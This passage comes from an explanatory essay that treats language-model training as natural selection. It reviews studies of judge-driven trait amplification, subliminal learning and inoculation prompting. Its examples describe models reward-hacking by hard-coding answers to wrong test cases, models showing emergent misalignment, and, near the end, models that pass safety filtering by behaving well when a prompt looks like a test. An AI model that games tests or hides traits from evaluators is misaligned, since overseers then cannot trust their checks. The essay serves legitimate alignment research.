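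The same pattern appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion weights, and in a version where the model reasoned in English or Chinese instead of giving a name. The case is still artificial, because Barzdukas and colleagues made the two habits easy to tell apart and gave each a fixed set of behaviours. They don't expect natural failures to look much like this.

### Changing how often each strategy pays

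Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, varied how often each of two strategies earned a reward, instead of just reversing which one did. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic problems that use only eleven numbers and wrap around like a clock. They renamed the numbers so that the model couldn't rely on arithmetic it already knew. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a series of operations, and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

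The researchers trained three versions of the model using two ways of reasoning. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation problems but leads to an equation with an unknown in inversion problems. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from last to first, which suits inversion problems. One version learned only forward reasoning, one only backward reasoning, and one saw each example solved in one of the two ways, chosen at random. The researchers then trained all three with reinforcement learning on harder problems, rewarding correct answers. The table gives accuracy on those harder problems before and after reinforcement learning.

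| Reasoning taught | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Models that had learned only one strategy never got better at the problems that needed the other. Models that had learned both solved nearly all the problems, because they came to use forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this routing, and it took only about 40 training steps to develop.

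The second row also shows that accuracy can rise without selection between strategies. The backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems with no other strategy to choose, so it must have become better at carrying out the one it had. When the researchers trained on easier problems instead, the backward-only model no longer improved, but the model that knew both strategies still learned to choose between them.

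In a further experiment with models that knew both strategies, evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems. The share of forward reasoning ended near 50%, 75% and 90% respectively. This supports the view that reward determined the shares, because the conditions differed only in how often each strategy earned it. A general bias towards forward reasoning would have raised its share in the 50% condition too, but it stayed at about half. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had only three runs per condition, each from a separately fine-tuned model, but drift is unlikely to have brought the share close to the predicted value in all three conditions.

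The same figures show that each strategy took over only on the problems it suited. Before reinforcement learning, the forward-only model was about 85 points more accurate than the backward-only model on evaluation problems and about 28 points less accurate on inversion problems. If these gaps are a rough guide to the difference in reward, forward reasoning had an overall advantage of about 29 points in the 50% arm, 57 in the 75% arm and 74 in the 90% arm. If the strategy with the higher average reward had simply taken over, as one answer format did in Zhao and colleagues' models, forward reasoning would have approached 100% in every arm.

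Routing also limits what the comparison between arms can prove. A model that already matches strategies to problems will use forward reasoning 90% of the time on a set with 90% evaluation problems, without further training. So the clearest evidence of selection is the change within each arm from choosing strategies at random to choosing them by problem type. To test whether the mix of problems also changed the models, researchers could give all the trained models the same balanced set. If the models had learned only routing, each would use forward reasoning about half the time.

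The same error can occur whenever someone measures a habit over a changing set of training problems. If a developer adds harder problems during a run and the model checks its work mostly on hard problems, checking will become more common even if the model is no more likely to check its work on any given problem. Measuring the habit separately for each type of problem avoids this.

### Habits that nobody planted

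In all these experiments the winning habit was present before the reinforcement learning began, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear. They also tested whether models could learn to solve chains of problems, each using the answer to the one before. Models that had seen chains of two during fine-tuning learned to solve chains of three to five. Models that had seen only single problems didn't improve, although they could solve each problem in the chain separately.

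Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a different conclusion. They trained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew everything it had seen and could inspect every step it later wrote. Then they rewarded only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at the simple steps, then began to combine them, sometimes collapsing several steps into one or doing independent steps at once. It eventually solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone helped early on, but the gains then levelled off.

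New strategies appeared only if the original training had organised the simple steps into procedures that the model could later shorten. This may partly explain the disagreement, since the two groups' models had learned very different things before reinforcement learning.

Selection can explain why such a shortcut spread after it first appeared, but not why it appeared. The first shortcut might have been a lucky sample, or a side effect of updates that strengthened the simple steps. Running the training many times from the same starting weights would help distinguish these explanations, as the separate cultures did for Luria and Delbrück.

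## Letting a judge choose a model's next training data

In most of the experiments with planted habits, a fixed rule compared each final answer with a known solution. When there is no known solution, as with advice or tone, developers often let a language model judge the answers. The answers it picks become training data, and the newly trained model writes the next set of answers. The developers may not know which traits make the judge more likely to choose an answer, and therefore which traits the repeated training selects for.

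In July 2026 a researcher published a forum post on "value dynamics" from a five-week course project. The evidence is modest because the project covered two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, with a few rounds of training per run. But the researcher measured the selection differential in each round and compared it with what the model did next, as a test of selection requires.

### One round of the loop

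The researcher first planted a trait by fine-tuning. Some models learned to prefer risky gambles and others to write insecure code. Each round then had four steps:

1. The model writes six candidate answers to each prompt.
2. A judge compares each candidate with an alternative answer and keeps the two candidates it likes best.
3. The researcher fine-tunes the model on the kept answers.
4. The researcher measures the trait again on prompts that were not part of the training.

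For the gambling models, the trait is the share of answers that pick the risky gamble. For the insecure-code models, the researcher asked three fixed questions about the model's coding habits, and a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers from 0 to 1. This score measures how the model describes its code, which may differ from the code it writes. The runs also varied in the judge and the source of the candidates and alternatives.

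### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the result of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, R is the response (the change in the average from one generation to the next), and h² is the heritability, the fraction of S that carries over to the offspring. In the mice bred for running, h² was about 0.19.

For the judging loop, the researcher assumed that the trait carries over fully, so the model's trait value after training should equal the average of the answers it trained on. This assumption is more reasonable for fine-tuning than for breeding mice, because fine-tuning makes a model imitate the answers that the judge kept. A mouse may run far because of luck or its surroundings, which its young don't inherit.

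To forecast S, the researcher used two quantities. One is σ, the standard deviation of the trait among the six candidates for a prompt, averaged over prompts. The other is ρ, the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait, which runs from −1 to 1. The forecast is their product:

S ≈ σ × ρ

Suppose three of the six answers to each prompt take the gamble, so σ is 0.5, and the judge's preferences correlate with gambling at 0.4. Then S is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and gambles should make up 70% of the kept answers, up from 50%. The 70% is an average over many prompts, since the two answers kept for any single prompt can include only zero, one or two gambles. If the judge's preferences are uncorrelated with gambling, or if all six answers make the same choice, S is zero.

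Breeders would include a third factor, the intensity of selection (i), which is how many standard deviations the kept answers' average score from the judge is above the mean for all answers. An answer that scores one standard deviation above the mean should be ρ standard deviations above average in the trait, so the full formula is S = i × σ × ρ. If the judge's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of six answers is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second best is 0.64 above it. The intensity is therefore (1.27 + 0.64)/2, or about 0.95, which changes the forecast in the example only from 0.20 to 0.19.

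The factor is close to one only because the judge keeps two of the six answers. It would be 1.27 if the judge kept only the best answer and 0.70 if it kept the best three, so anyone applying the formula to a different loop has to include the factor.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives average errors on the trait's scale from 0 to 1.

| What the researcher forecast | Error of the forecast | Error if assuming no change |
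|---|---|---|
| Next value, from the answers just kept (340 rounds) | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Value after one round, from first-round measurements | 0.100 | 0.31 |
| Value after four rounds, from first-round measurements | 0.130 | 0.43 |
| Final value of a run, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The first row tests transmission. The models did move towards the average of what the judge had kept, and the rule has no adjustable numbers to tune to the results. Some of the remaining error comes from estimating each value from a limited number of sampled answers.

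The product σ × ρ was also close to the actual selection differentials, accounting for about 80% of their variation (R² = 0.80) over 367 rounds with recorded judge scores. Some of this fit is expected, because ρ is calculated from the same scores that decided which answers the judge kept. The result shows that σ and ρ summarise the judge's choices well, but not why the judge made them.

Forecasting a whole run from its first round is harder. The forecast did much better than assuming no change, but that is a weak baseline because the judge was moving many of these runs a long way. A stronger baseline would be to predict that each run ends at whichever extreme the judge favoured in the first round.

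Most of the change came in the first rounds, and then the runs levelled off. The formula gives a reason to expect this, because the largest possible σ falls from 0.5 when half the answers are gambles to about 0.3 when 90% are, and to zero when all of them are. Breeders use the term "selection limit" for the point where a population stops responding to selection. The most obvious cause is that selection has used up the variation.

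The researcher then added randomness to the forecast's trait measurements, judge's choices and training results. Simulated runs changed direction about as often as real ones (1.22 times per run versus 1.20), and their final values had a similar standard deviation (0.387 versus 0.370). The simulation's 80% bands contained 89% of the real final values, so they were somewhat too wide.

### Two interventions, each made once

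First-round measurements might predict the end of a run even if what they measure doesn't cause it, because both could depend on something about the model that nobody measured. Finding out whether variation and the judge's preferences move the trait requires changing them, so the researcher ran two experiments, one for each.

In one experiment, the model's answers had become so similar that the judge's choices made no difference, and the trait stopped changing. It began changing again when the researcher mixed in answers from the original model. This fits the idea that selection needs variation, but the added answers can also change the trait without any selection. Suppose the trained model always chooses a gamble and the original model does so half the time. If each supplies three of the six candidate answers, about 75% of the candidates will be gambles. Keeping two at random for training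 would then lower the model's gambling rate from 100% to about 75%, because the model would be imitating a different mixture of answers. Biologists face the same problem when newcomers join a population. The right control is to add the same answers but keep two at random.

The other intervention replaced the judge partway through a run. Gambling had risen nearly to the top of the scale while the original model judged the answers. The researcher then switched to a judge that always prefers the less risky answer, which sets ρ to −1, and gambling began to fall.

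Such a judge can shift a model from gambles to safe answers even when safe answers are rare. Suppose the judge keeps two answers from each set of six, and each answer independently has a 5% chance of being safe. Nearly three quarters of the sets then contain no safe answer, so the judge has to keep two gambles. Most of the other sets contain one safe answer, which the judge keeps along with one gamble. Safe answers end up as about 15% of what it keeps. If training reproduces that share exactly, the next round raises it to 42% and the one after that to 88%.

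The trait's fall after the change of judge is better evidence of a cause than the forecasts are, because the change came from outside the loop. The experiment still needs a copy of the same run that continues under the old judge, because a trait near the top of its scale has little room to rise, and chance or imperfect imitation could produce some of the fall. Selecting in both directions, with several runs each way from the same checkpoint, would be better still.

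### What the judge is selecting for

The replacement judge selects for low risk, in Sober's sense, because riskiness is the only thing that affects its choice. It would be just as likely to choose an equally safe answer with worse reasoning or a ruder tone. Traits that go with safe answers, such as brevity, can still spread by hitchhiking.

With an ordinary language model as judge, ρ establishes only selection *of* a trait. The judge may tend to choose confident answers, and a model trained to gamble may sound most confident when it recommends a gamble. Gambling would then spread even though it did not itself affect the judge's choices. The product σ × ρ would still forecast the result, because a forecast needs only the correlation. The forecast would fail if gambling and confidence stopped being linked, for example if the model learned to recommend safe choices confidently.

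Testing whether a judge selects for risk is easy because it requires no further training. The researcher can take an answer the judge kept, rewrite it to recommend the safe option in the same tone and at the same length, and have the judge compare the rewrite with the same alternative. If the judge picks both versions over the alternative equally often, it was selecting for something other than risk. This applies the knockout test to the judge's preference instead of a reward.

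In the insecure-code runs, the original model scored how insecure the answers were. If the same model is also the judge, any quirk in how it reads the answers can affect both the trait score and the preference, which would inflate the correlation between them. Using a separate scorer would remove this problem.

### Runs that differed only by random seed

In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, the trait rose in some runs and fell in others. The researcher attributes most of the remaining forecast error to changes during a run in ρ, the judge's correlation with the trait. This correlation depends on the answers being judged, which change with each round of training.

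Suppose the judge prefers thorough explanations, and thoroughness is at first almost unrelated to risk. In one run, the first few safe answers happen to be more thorough, so the judge keeps them. The model then learns to explain safe choices well, which makes the judge more likely to prefer them in the next round. In another run, the first few gambles happen to be more thorough, and the model learns to explain gambles well instead. When ρ starts near zero, a small chance difference like this can determine whether it becomes positive or negative.

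In such a case, the judge did keep more of the trait in one run and less of it in the other, but chance determined which way it selected. Drift alone therefore doesn't explain the outcome. Something similar happened in the fruit-fly populations with few founders. So a single run in which a judge's choices raise a trait can't show that the judge generally favours it, because the same judge might lower it in the next run.

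### Repeated fine-tuning without a judge

A trait might also rise because the model trains repeatedly on its own answers, whatever a judge does. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. They planted one of seven traits in a model. The traits included sycophancy, superstitious optimism, hopelessness and a mystical tone they call bliss. The model wrote answers to open-ended prompts, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers without filtering them. That copy wrote the answers for the next copy, and so on. Because every cycle started from the same initial weights, a trait could pass from one model to the next only through the answers.

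GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100 on twelve prompts. A run counted as amplification if the score in any cycle from the fourth onward was at least 15 points higher than the score of the first model with the planted trait. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scoring.

By this measure, amplification was rare. In the experiments where models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, it occurred in 12 of 270 runs. Among the chat models, a few combinations of settings produced it. Superstitious optimism amplified when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and faded almost to nothing when they used 26. In most other runs, traits stayed level or declined.

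Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the chat runs that had amplified the planted trait, using new random seeds. When they reused the original model with the planted trait, 43 of 170 repeats amplified it again, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they also planted the trait afresh, only one of 170 did. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the planted trait from about 5% to about 40% of the scale, so a newly trained model often failed to acquire the trait and there was nothing to amplify. The drop to one in 170 therefore doesn't show that amplification was always due to chance in the later cycles.

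Some of the amplification was also doubtful evidence of a stronger trait. One model scored near the maximum for superstitious optimism with answers that were mostly repeated lucky emojis.

### Whether this serves as an unselected control

These results make it unlikely that self-training alone caused the large changes in the judged runs. But they can't show how much of those changes the judge caused, because the two projects differed in their traits, prompts and amounts of data. The amount of data matters a great deal. With 30 documents per cycle, bliss and misalignment increased in some runs with the largest document-writing model, but with 50 they stayed level or declined. With 250 or 1,000 chat answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant.

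The comparison also depends on whether traits fade without selection. If imitation weakens a trait in every round, a judge that only holds the trait steady is selecting for it. The proper control is therefore the same loop with two of the six answers kept at random.

Restarting from the initial weights might also have prevented small gains from adding up. Roe and colleagues checked this by continuing from the previous model's weights instead, but traits still did not grow reliably. The document-writing model they tested showed no significant amplification, and hopelessness in the chat models was about as erratic as before.

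Traits grew reliably in a loop that used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. When weights carried over between cycles, superstitious optimism and bliss rose strongly, misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely rose. Most of this growth disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial weights.

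This loop selects answers only by whether the latest model wrote them, but that is still selection, so the loop is not an unselected control. The latest model shows the planted trait more than the initial model does, so the preferred answers contain more of the trait than the rejected ones, even though nobody chose them for it. Roe and colleagues present the loop as a simplified version of users who keep preferring a model's most recent answers. In that situation, a trait could grow even if users didn't particularly like it.

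### From a small loop to ordinary post-training

Ordinary post-training has several stages and uses many kinds of data. One of the judged models belongs to the OLMo-3 family, and *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that the values OLMo-3 shows change over post-training in ways that may be unintended. For example, the model becomes less safe after the DPO stage. The paper describes a way to trace such changes to particular data and retrain without it, but says it is unclear how the data causes them and treats predicting them from the data as an open problem.

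Prediction was easier in the judging loop because the researcher had planted the trait and so knew what to score in every candidate. Someone examining a real preference dataset would first have to guess which of many traits to measure. The forecast also assumes that any trait the model learns from the kept answers is visible in them, but a model can learn a trait from text in which no reader would notice it.

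## Traits that spread although the selected answers do not show them

The forecasts in the judging loop worked because each new model came to resemble the answers it had trained on. That does not always happen, so developers cannot rely on keeping a trait out of a model by deleting every answer that shows it. In several experiments, researchers deleted those answers and the trait spread anyway.

### Deleting every answer that cheats

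In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each had one incorrect test case. A correct program fails that test, so a program can pass every test only if it makes a special exception for the incorrect one. The researchers counted such an exception as a hack.

The researchers collected answers under a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its program. The model hacked 28% of the time under this prompt. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones that weren't hacks, and had a second model look for any hacks that remained. They also searched by hand and removed two or three that the second model had missed, which left 146 answers.

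They then fine-tuned the model on these answers, either keeping the system prompt that had encouraged hacking or removing it, so that the same answers followed an ordinary request. On new problems of the same kind, training with the prompt lowered the hack rate, while training without it raised the hack rate significantly above that of the untrained model.

Selection for hacking can't explain this rise. The researchers kept no hacks, although 28% of the answers they could choose from were hacks, so the selection differential was −28 percentage points. In the Price equation, the rise must therefore come from the transmission term.

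The model probably learned to hack from the reasoning that came before each program. The researchers had filtered out programs with hacks, but not reasoning about hacks. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the kept answers, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one answer, it noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered a workaround for the wrong tests, then wrote a correct program.

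Here is a made-up example of how such reasoning could raise the hack rate. Suppose the model thinks about getting round the tests in 10% of its answers to ordinary requests and in 60% under the encouraging prompt, and acts on the thought a little under half the time. It then hacks in about 5% of ordinary answers and 28% of encouraged ones. Deleting the hacks leaves 72 of every 100 encouraged answers, and 32 of those 72, or 44%, still contain the thought. If the model learns to answer ordinary requests this way, it will have the thought in 44% of its answers instead of 10%. If it still acts on the thought as often, its hack rate will rise from 5% to 21%. The filter makes the thought less common in the encouraged answers, but the prompt had raised its frequency so much that it is still far more common there than in the model's original answers to ordinary requests.

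Training also works against hacking, because every kept answer ends with an honest program. This effect should matter more for a model that already hacks often. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers without the prompt, the hack rate rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. But in every model, the rate ended higher than after training with the prompt.

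Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks it supports his view that training strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded answer. A commenter on the post argued that training on written reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more common, but that the update to the weights favours the easiest way of producing the same text, which may not be the computation that originally produced it. The experiment mainly supports the claim about written reasoning.

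The researchers found the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The best next test would be to delete the reasoning and train on the programs alone. If hacking no longer rose, the reasoning must have caused the increase. Azarbal has also worked on the reverse procedure, which collects answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then trains on them with more permissive prompts.

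### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In Azarbal and colleagues' data, a careful reader could find the trait in the reasoning. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported that a trait can also spread through text in which no reader would find it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
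2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second copy of the same original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. When researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than before.

The filter checks only the format, so coming from a teacher that prefers cats doesn't help a list pass. In similar experiments, students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher didn't acquire the preference. The preference therefore spread by transmission.

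Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model represents text internally as long lists of values called activations. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts these values in a roughly constant direction. When they removed this shift from the teacher's activations but kept the prompt, the teacher's numbers lost nearly all their effect. When they added the shift to a model without the prompt, its numbers passed on the preference.

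The same shift changes both which animal the model prefers and, slightly, which numbers it writes, much as one gene can affect two traits. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference, so the shift explains much of the transfer, but perhaps not all of it.

This would also explain why Cloud and colleagues saw transfer mainly between models with the same starting point. In another model, the shift that produces a love of cats might have a different effect on numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the two models shared, using families of small models in which they could change the random starting weights and the original training data separately. The table shows how many students preferred the target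 animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median gain among those students. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 6% of students in this group.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia students above all controls | Their median gain (points) | OLMo students above all controls | Their median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
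| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For the Pythia models, "training data" means the order of the data, and for the OLMo models it means the whole collection of text. Transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, but in both families it was much stronger when teacher and student were the same model. Sharing only the starting weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so they make transfer between different models look stronger than it usually was.

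Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different checkpoints of the same Pythia model. A teacher taken 85,000 steps into the original training passed its preference more strongly to students from later checkpoints than to a student from its own. The students trained on the same numbers, so selection among those numbers can't explain the difference. How much a trait spreads therefore depends on how the student's weights respond to the data as well as on what the data contains.

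Transfer also depends on how the model is trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the original weights instead. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

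The test prompt also greatly affected how often the trait appeared. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a model's rate of choosing wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as training. With no system prompt, the rate was only 12.9%. A researcher who tested the model only without the prompt might have concluded that the trait had hardly spread.

### The same answers under a different instruction

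Two research groups have used an added instruction to change what a model learns from fixed answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on them showed both traits on unrelated questions. The researchers trained another copy on the same solutions with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, it answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was an instruction to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

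The method is called inoculation because researchers prompt for the unwanted trait during training. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by expressing hostility to humans, which is known as emergent misalignment. When the training prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed much less emergent misalignment. A more detailed prompt, which described the model's code as often containing a subtle error, also reduced emergent misalignment, but a placebo prompt with similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

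In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Although every training example was a hack, inoculation reduced hacking on new problems. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model did better than the untrained one, probably because the examples had also taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. The results are averages over five training runs per arm.

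These comparisons hold selection fixed. The model trains on exactly the same answers in both arms, so each trait is equally common in both. If a trait's advantage alone determined how far it spread, the two arms would end up alike except for chance. They didn't, so something else must matter too, and the researchers changed only the instruction. Advantage can still matter, as it did when researchers reversed which planted habit gave an advantage.

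Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model chooses between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish a probability of p. A Spanish training example then pushes up the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 1% without an instruction and 95% with one, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. With the instruction, the model is already very likely to answer in Spanish, so its weights need to change less.

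Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four of the five cases they checked, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards (correlations from 0.57 to 0.90). The exception was the Qwen experiment just described. None of its instructions made the untrained model hack, yet some still worked well, so surprise can't be the whole explanation.

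Another possibility is that the model learns to show the trait only when the instruction is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tests this with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. In some settings these also suppressed traits, but in the Spanish-and-capitals setting they made both traits carry over better than usual. The results come from single training runs and vary a lot, so they don't show how much of inoculation works this way. The post suggests that the model quickly learns to tie the trait to a relevant instruction, so there is less pressure to learn it in general. This could explain why relevant instructions usually work better even when they have no visible effect beforehand.

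A trait may seem to have gone if a model shows it only under certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against the effects of insecure code still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. So inoculation changes when a model shows a trait, and low rates under an ordinary prompt don't prove that the trait failed to spread.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that inoculation also works in reinforcement learning. A later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found the same pattern. Models that learned to hack their rewards became more misaligned in general, while models that never learned to hack did not. Models that learned to hack under an instruction presenting it as acceptable scored about as well as those that had never hacked. Teaching a model beforehand, by fine-tuning it on documents, that hacking is compatible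 with good behaviour did not give the same protection, even though the model then consistently professed this belief.

### Reasoning that may no longer help

Models trained by reinforcement learning often write long reasoning before they answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, argues that much of this reasoning doesn't help and is left over from training.

When a whole answer earns a high reward, the training algorithm makes all of its text more probable, including sentences that had no influence on the final decision. Such sentences can spread by hitchhiking on the decision. Reasoning could also help early in training and become unnecessary once the model can reach the answer without writing it out. "Vestigial" is the better word for that reasoning, because it once had an advantage. Both histories can leave the same useless text in a finished model.

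The post's main evidence comes from a game in which a model approves or rejects loan applications. Training rewards decisions that follow a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The trained model often wrote reasoning that didn't mention the rule, yet its decisions followed the rule 99.5% of the time. Andy Arditi, who had worked on the original experiment, then made the model decide immediately, without reasoning. Its decisions still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when Arditi also removed the request for reasoning from the prompt.

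This knockout test only partly supports the idea. The model can do most of the task without written reasoning, but its score fell by at least 18 points. The post attributes the loss to the unfamiliar format. Changing the prompt recovered almost eight points, which suggests that format matters, but reasoning may account for some of the remaining loss.

Other work suggests that models can keep reasoning after they no longer need to. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) describes models that first fail without reasoning, then reason but still fail, then succeed with reasoning, and finally succeed without it. We would expect this pattern if the reasoning is vestigial, but not if it never helped.

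*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) reports a more precise knockout, which weakened an internal signal that makes models interrupt themselves with phrases such as "Wait" and try another approach. Backtracking fell by about half, but accuracy didn't change in several model families. The paper concludes that backtracking isn't how reinforcement learning improves reasoning. I think this goes too far, because the backtracking that remained may have been the useful part. Backtracking could also have helped earlier in training, as planted habits that included it did in Gandhi and colleagues' number game.

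Useless text can have other causes. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) discusses models whose reasoning becomes unreadable after reinforcement learning, and lists vestigial reasoning as one possible cause. Another is that unstable training made the model produce meaningless text.

To confirm that a kind of reasoning hitchhiked, researchers would have to show that it never raised reward and that it spread because it accompanied rewarded answers. They could test the first claim by removing the reasoning at checkpoints throughout the run and comparing rewards. At each checkpoint, they should first briefly train a copy of the model to answer without the reasoning, so that the unfamiliar format doesn't lower its score. The reasoning is vestigial if removing it lowers reward only early in the run, and it may be a hitchhiker if removing it never lowers reward.

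For the second part, they could repeat the run but let the reward change only the probability of the final answer, not of the reasoning text. If the reasoning then stopped spreading, its earlier spread had depended on sharing credit with the answer. The same weights produce both, so training on the answer alone could still make the reasoning spread somewhat.

A commenter on the post suggested penalizing length, which would put useless text at a disadvantage. If the reasoning disappeared and the model's accuracy stayed the same, that accuracy evidently no longer depended on the reasoning. This wouldn't tell us how the reasoning had originally spread. According to the post, the penalty could also lead a model to pack hidden information into fewer words.

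### Whether selection acted on something hidden

One reply to all these experiments is that selection did cause the trait to spread, but by acting on something the researchers hadn't measured. This is correct for hitchhiking reasoning, where selection acts on the answer and the reasoning spreads with it.

The reply also somewhat weakens the evidence from Azarbal and colleagues, because their filter might have favoured suspicious reasoning. One commenter suggested that the filter may have removed mainly the problems that are easy to hack, leaving those where the model could talk about hacking but not do it. The researchers responded that ten attempts at each problem often produced an honest answer, even when the problem invited hacking. Someone would have to compare the reasoning before and after filtering to settle the matter. But hidden selection can't explain why training on the same answers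 lowered hacking when the original prompt was included and raised it when the prompt was left out.

For subliminal learning, Tang and colleagues looked for the hidden feature directly. They counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw that followed those frequencies. These artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So the data did contain a hidden feature, at least in some models, but it came from the teacher's preference. The filter checked only the format, so it would not have favoured this feature, and the unbiased teacher's numbers went through the same kind of filter.

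In another of their experiments, the student wrote ordinary text itself and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word. The student acquired the teacher's preference anyway. Selection among the teacher's answers can't explain this, because the teacher wrote none. The training signal could still have involved animals, since the teacher's probabilities covered animal names too. Tang and colleagues tried a version of this training that used only the teacher's ten most likely words. When they left out animal names, transfer fell sharply, although some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

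Inoculation experiments in fine-tuning rule out hidden selection most clearly. Both arms train on the same answers, so selection for a hidden feature of those answers can't make the arms differ. In reinforcement learning, the inoculation instruction also changes which answers the model writes, and therefore which ones are rewarded, so hidden selection remains possible. Researchers could rule it out by saving the answers and rewards from one run and training fresh copies of the model on them with and without the instruction, much as Schulz fixed the answers in advance for both copies of a model.

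## Selecting among checkpoints, training runs and populations

When developers release one checkpoint from a run, or discard the models that fail a test, they change which model people use but don't alter any model's weights. Their choice affects what later training produces only if the next model inherits something from the chosen one.

### Discarding runs that fail a test

Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 models with the same procedure and different random seeds, and 20% of them have a bad trait, such as lying about their work. A test catches 80% of the bad models and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It accepts 40 of the 200 bad models and 760 of the 800 others, so 5% of the accepted models (40 of 800) are bad.

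Filtering has reduced the share of models with the bad trait from 20% to 5% without changing any model. The selection differential is −15 percentage points, but no later model has inherited anything yet. If the laboratory trains another 1,000 models from scratch with the same procedure, 20% of them will have the trait too, however many earlier batches it has filtered.

If the laboratory continues training from the accepted models and the trait carries over unchanged, the next batch starts with 5% bad models. A second round of the same test would reduce that to about 1% if it again caught 80% of them. It may catch fewer, because every bad model in the second batch descends from one that passed the first round. If those ancestors passed because of something heritable, such as behaving well whenever a prompt looks like a test, the second round may catch none of their descendants, and the share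 would stay at about 5%. A test that selects against a trait can therefore also select for hiding it when the way of hiding it is inherited.

### What the next model inherits

Copying a model's weights passes on nearly all of its traits. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* and used it to train populations of 10 to 80 game-playing agents. One version periodically replaced each agent in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, slightly changed the copy's training settings, and continued training. With 40 agents on a set of 3D games, the best agent reached 106% of human performance on average, compared with 93% when the same number of agents trained separately with random settings.

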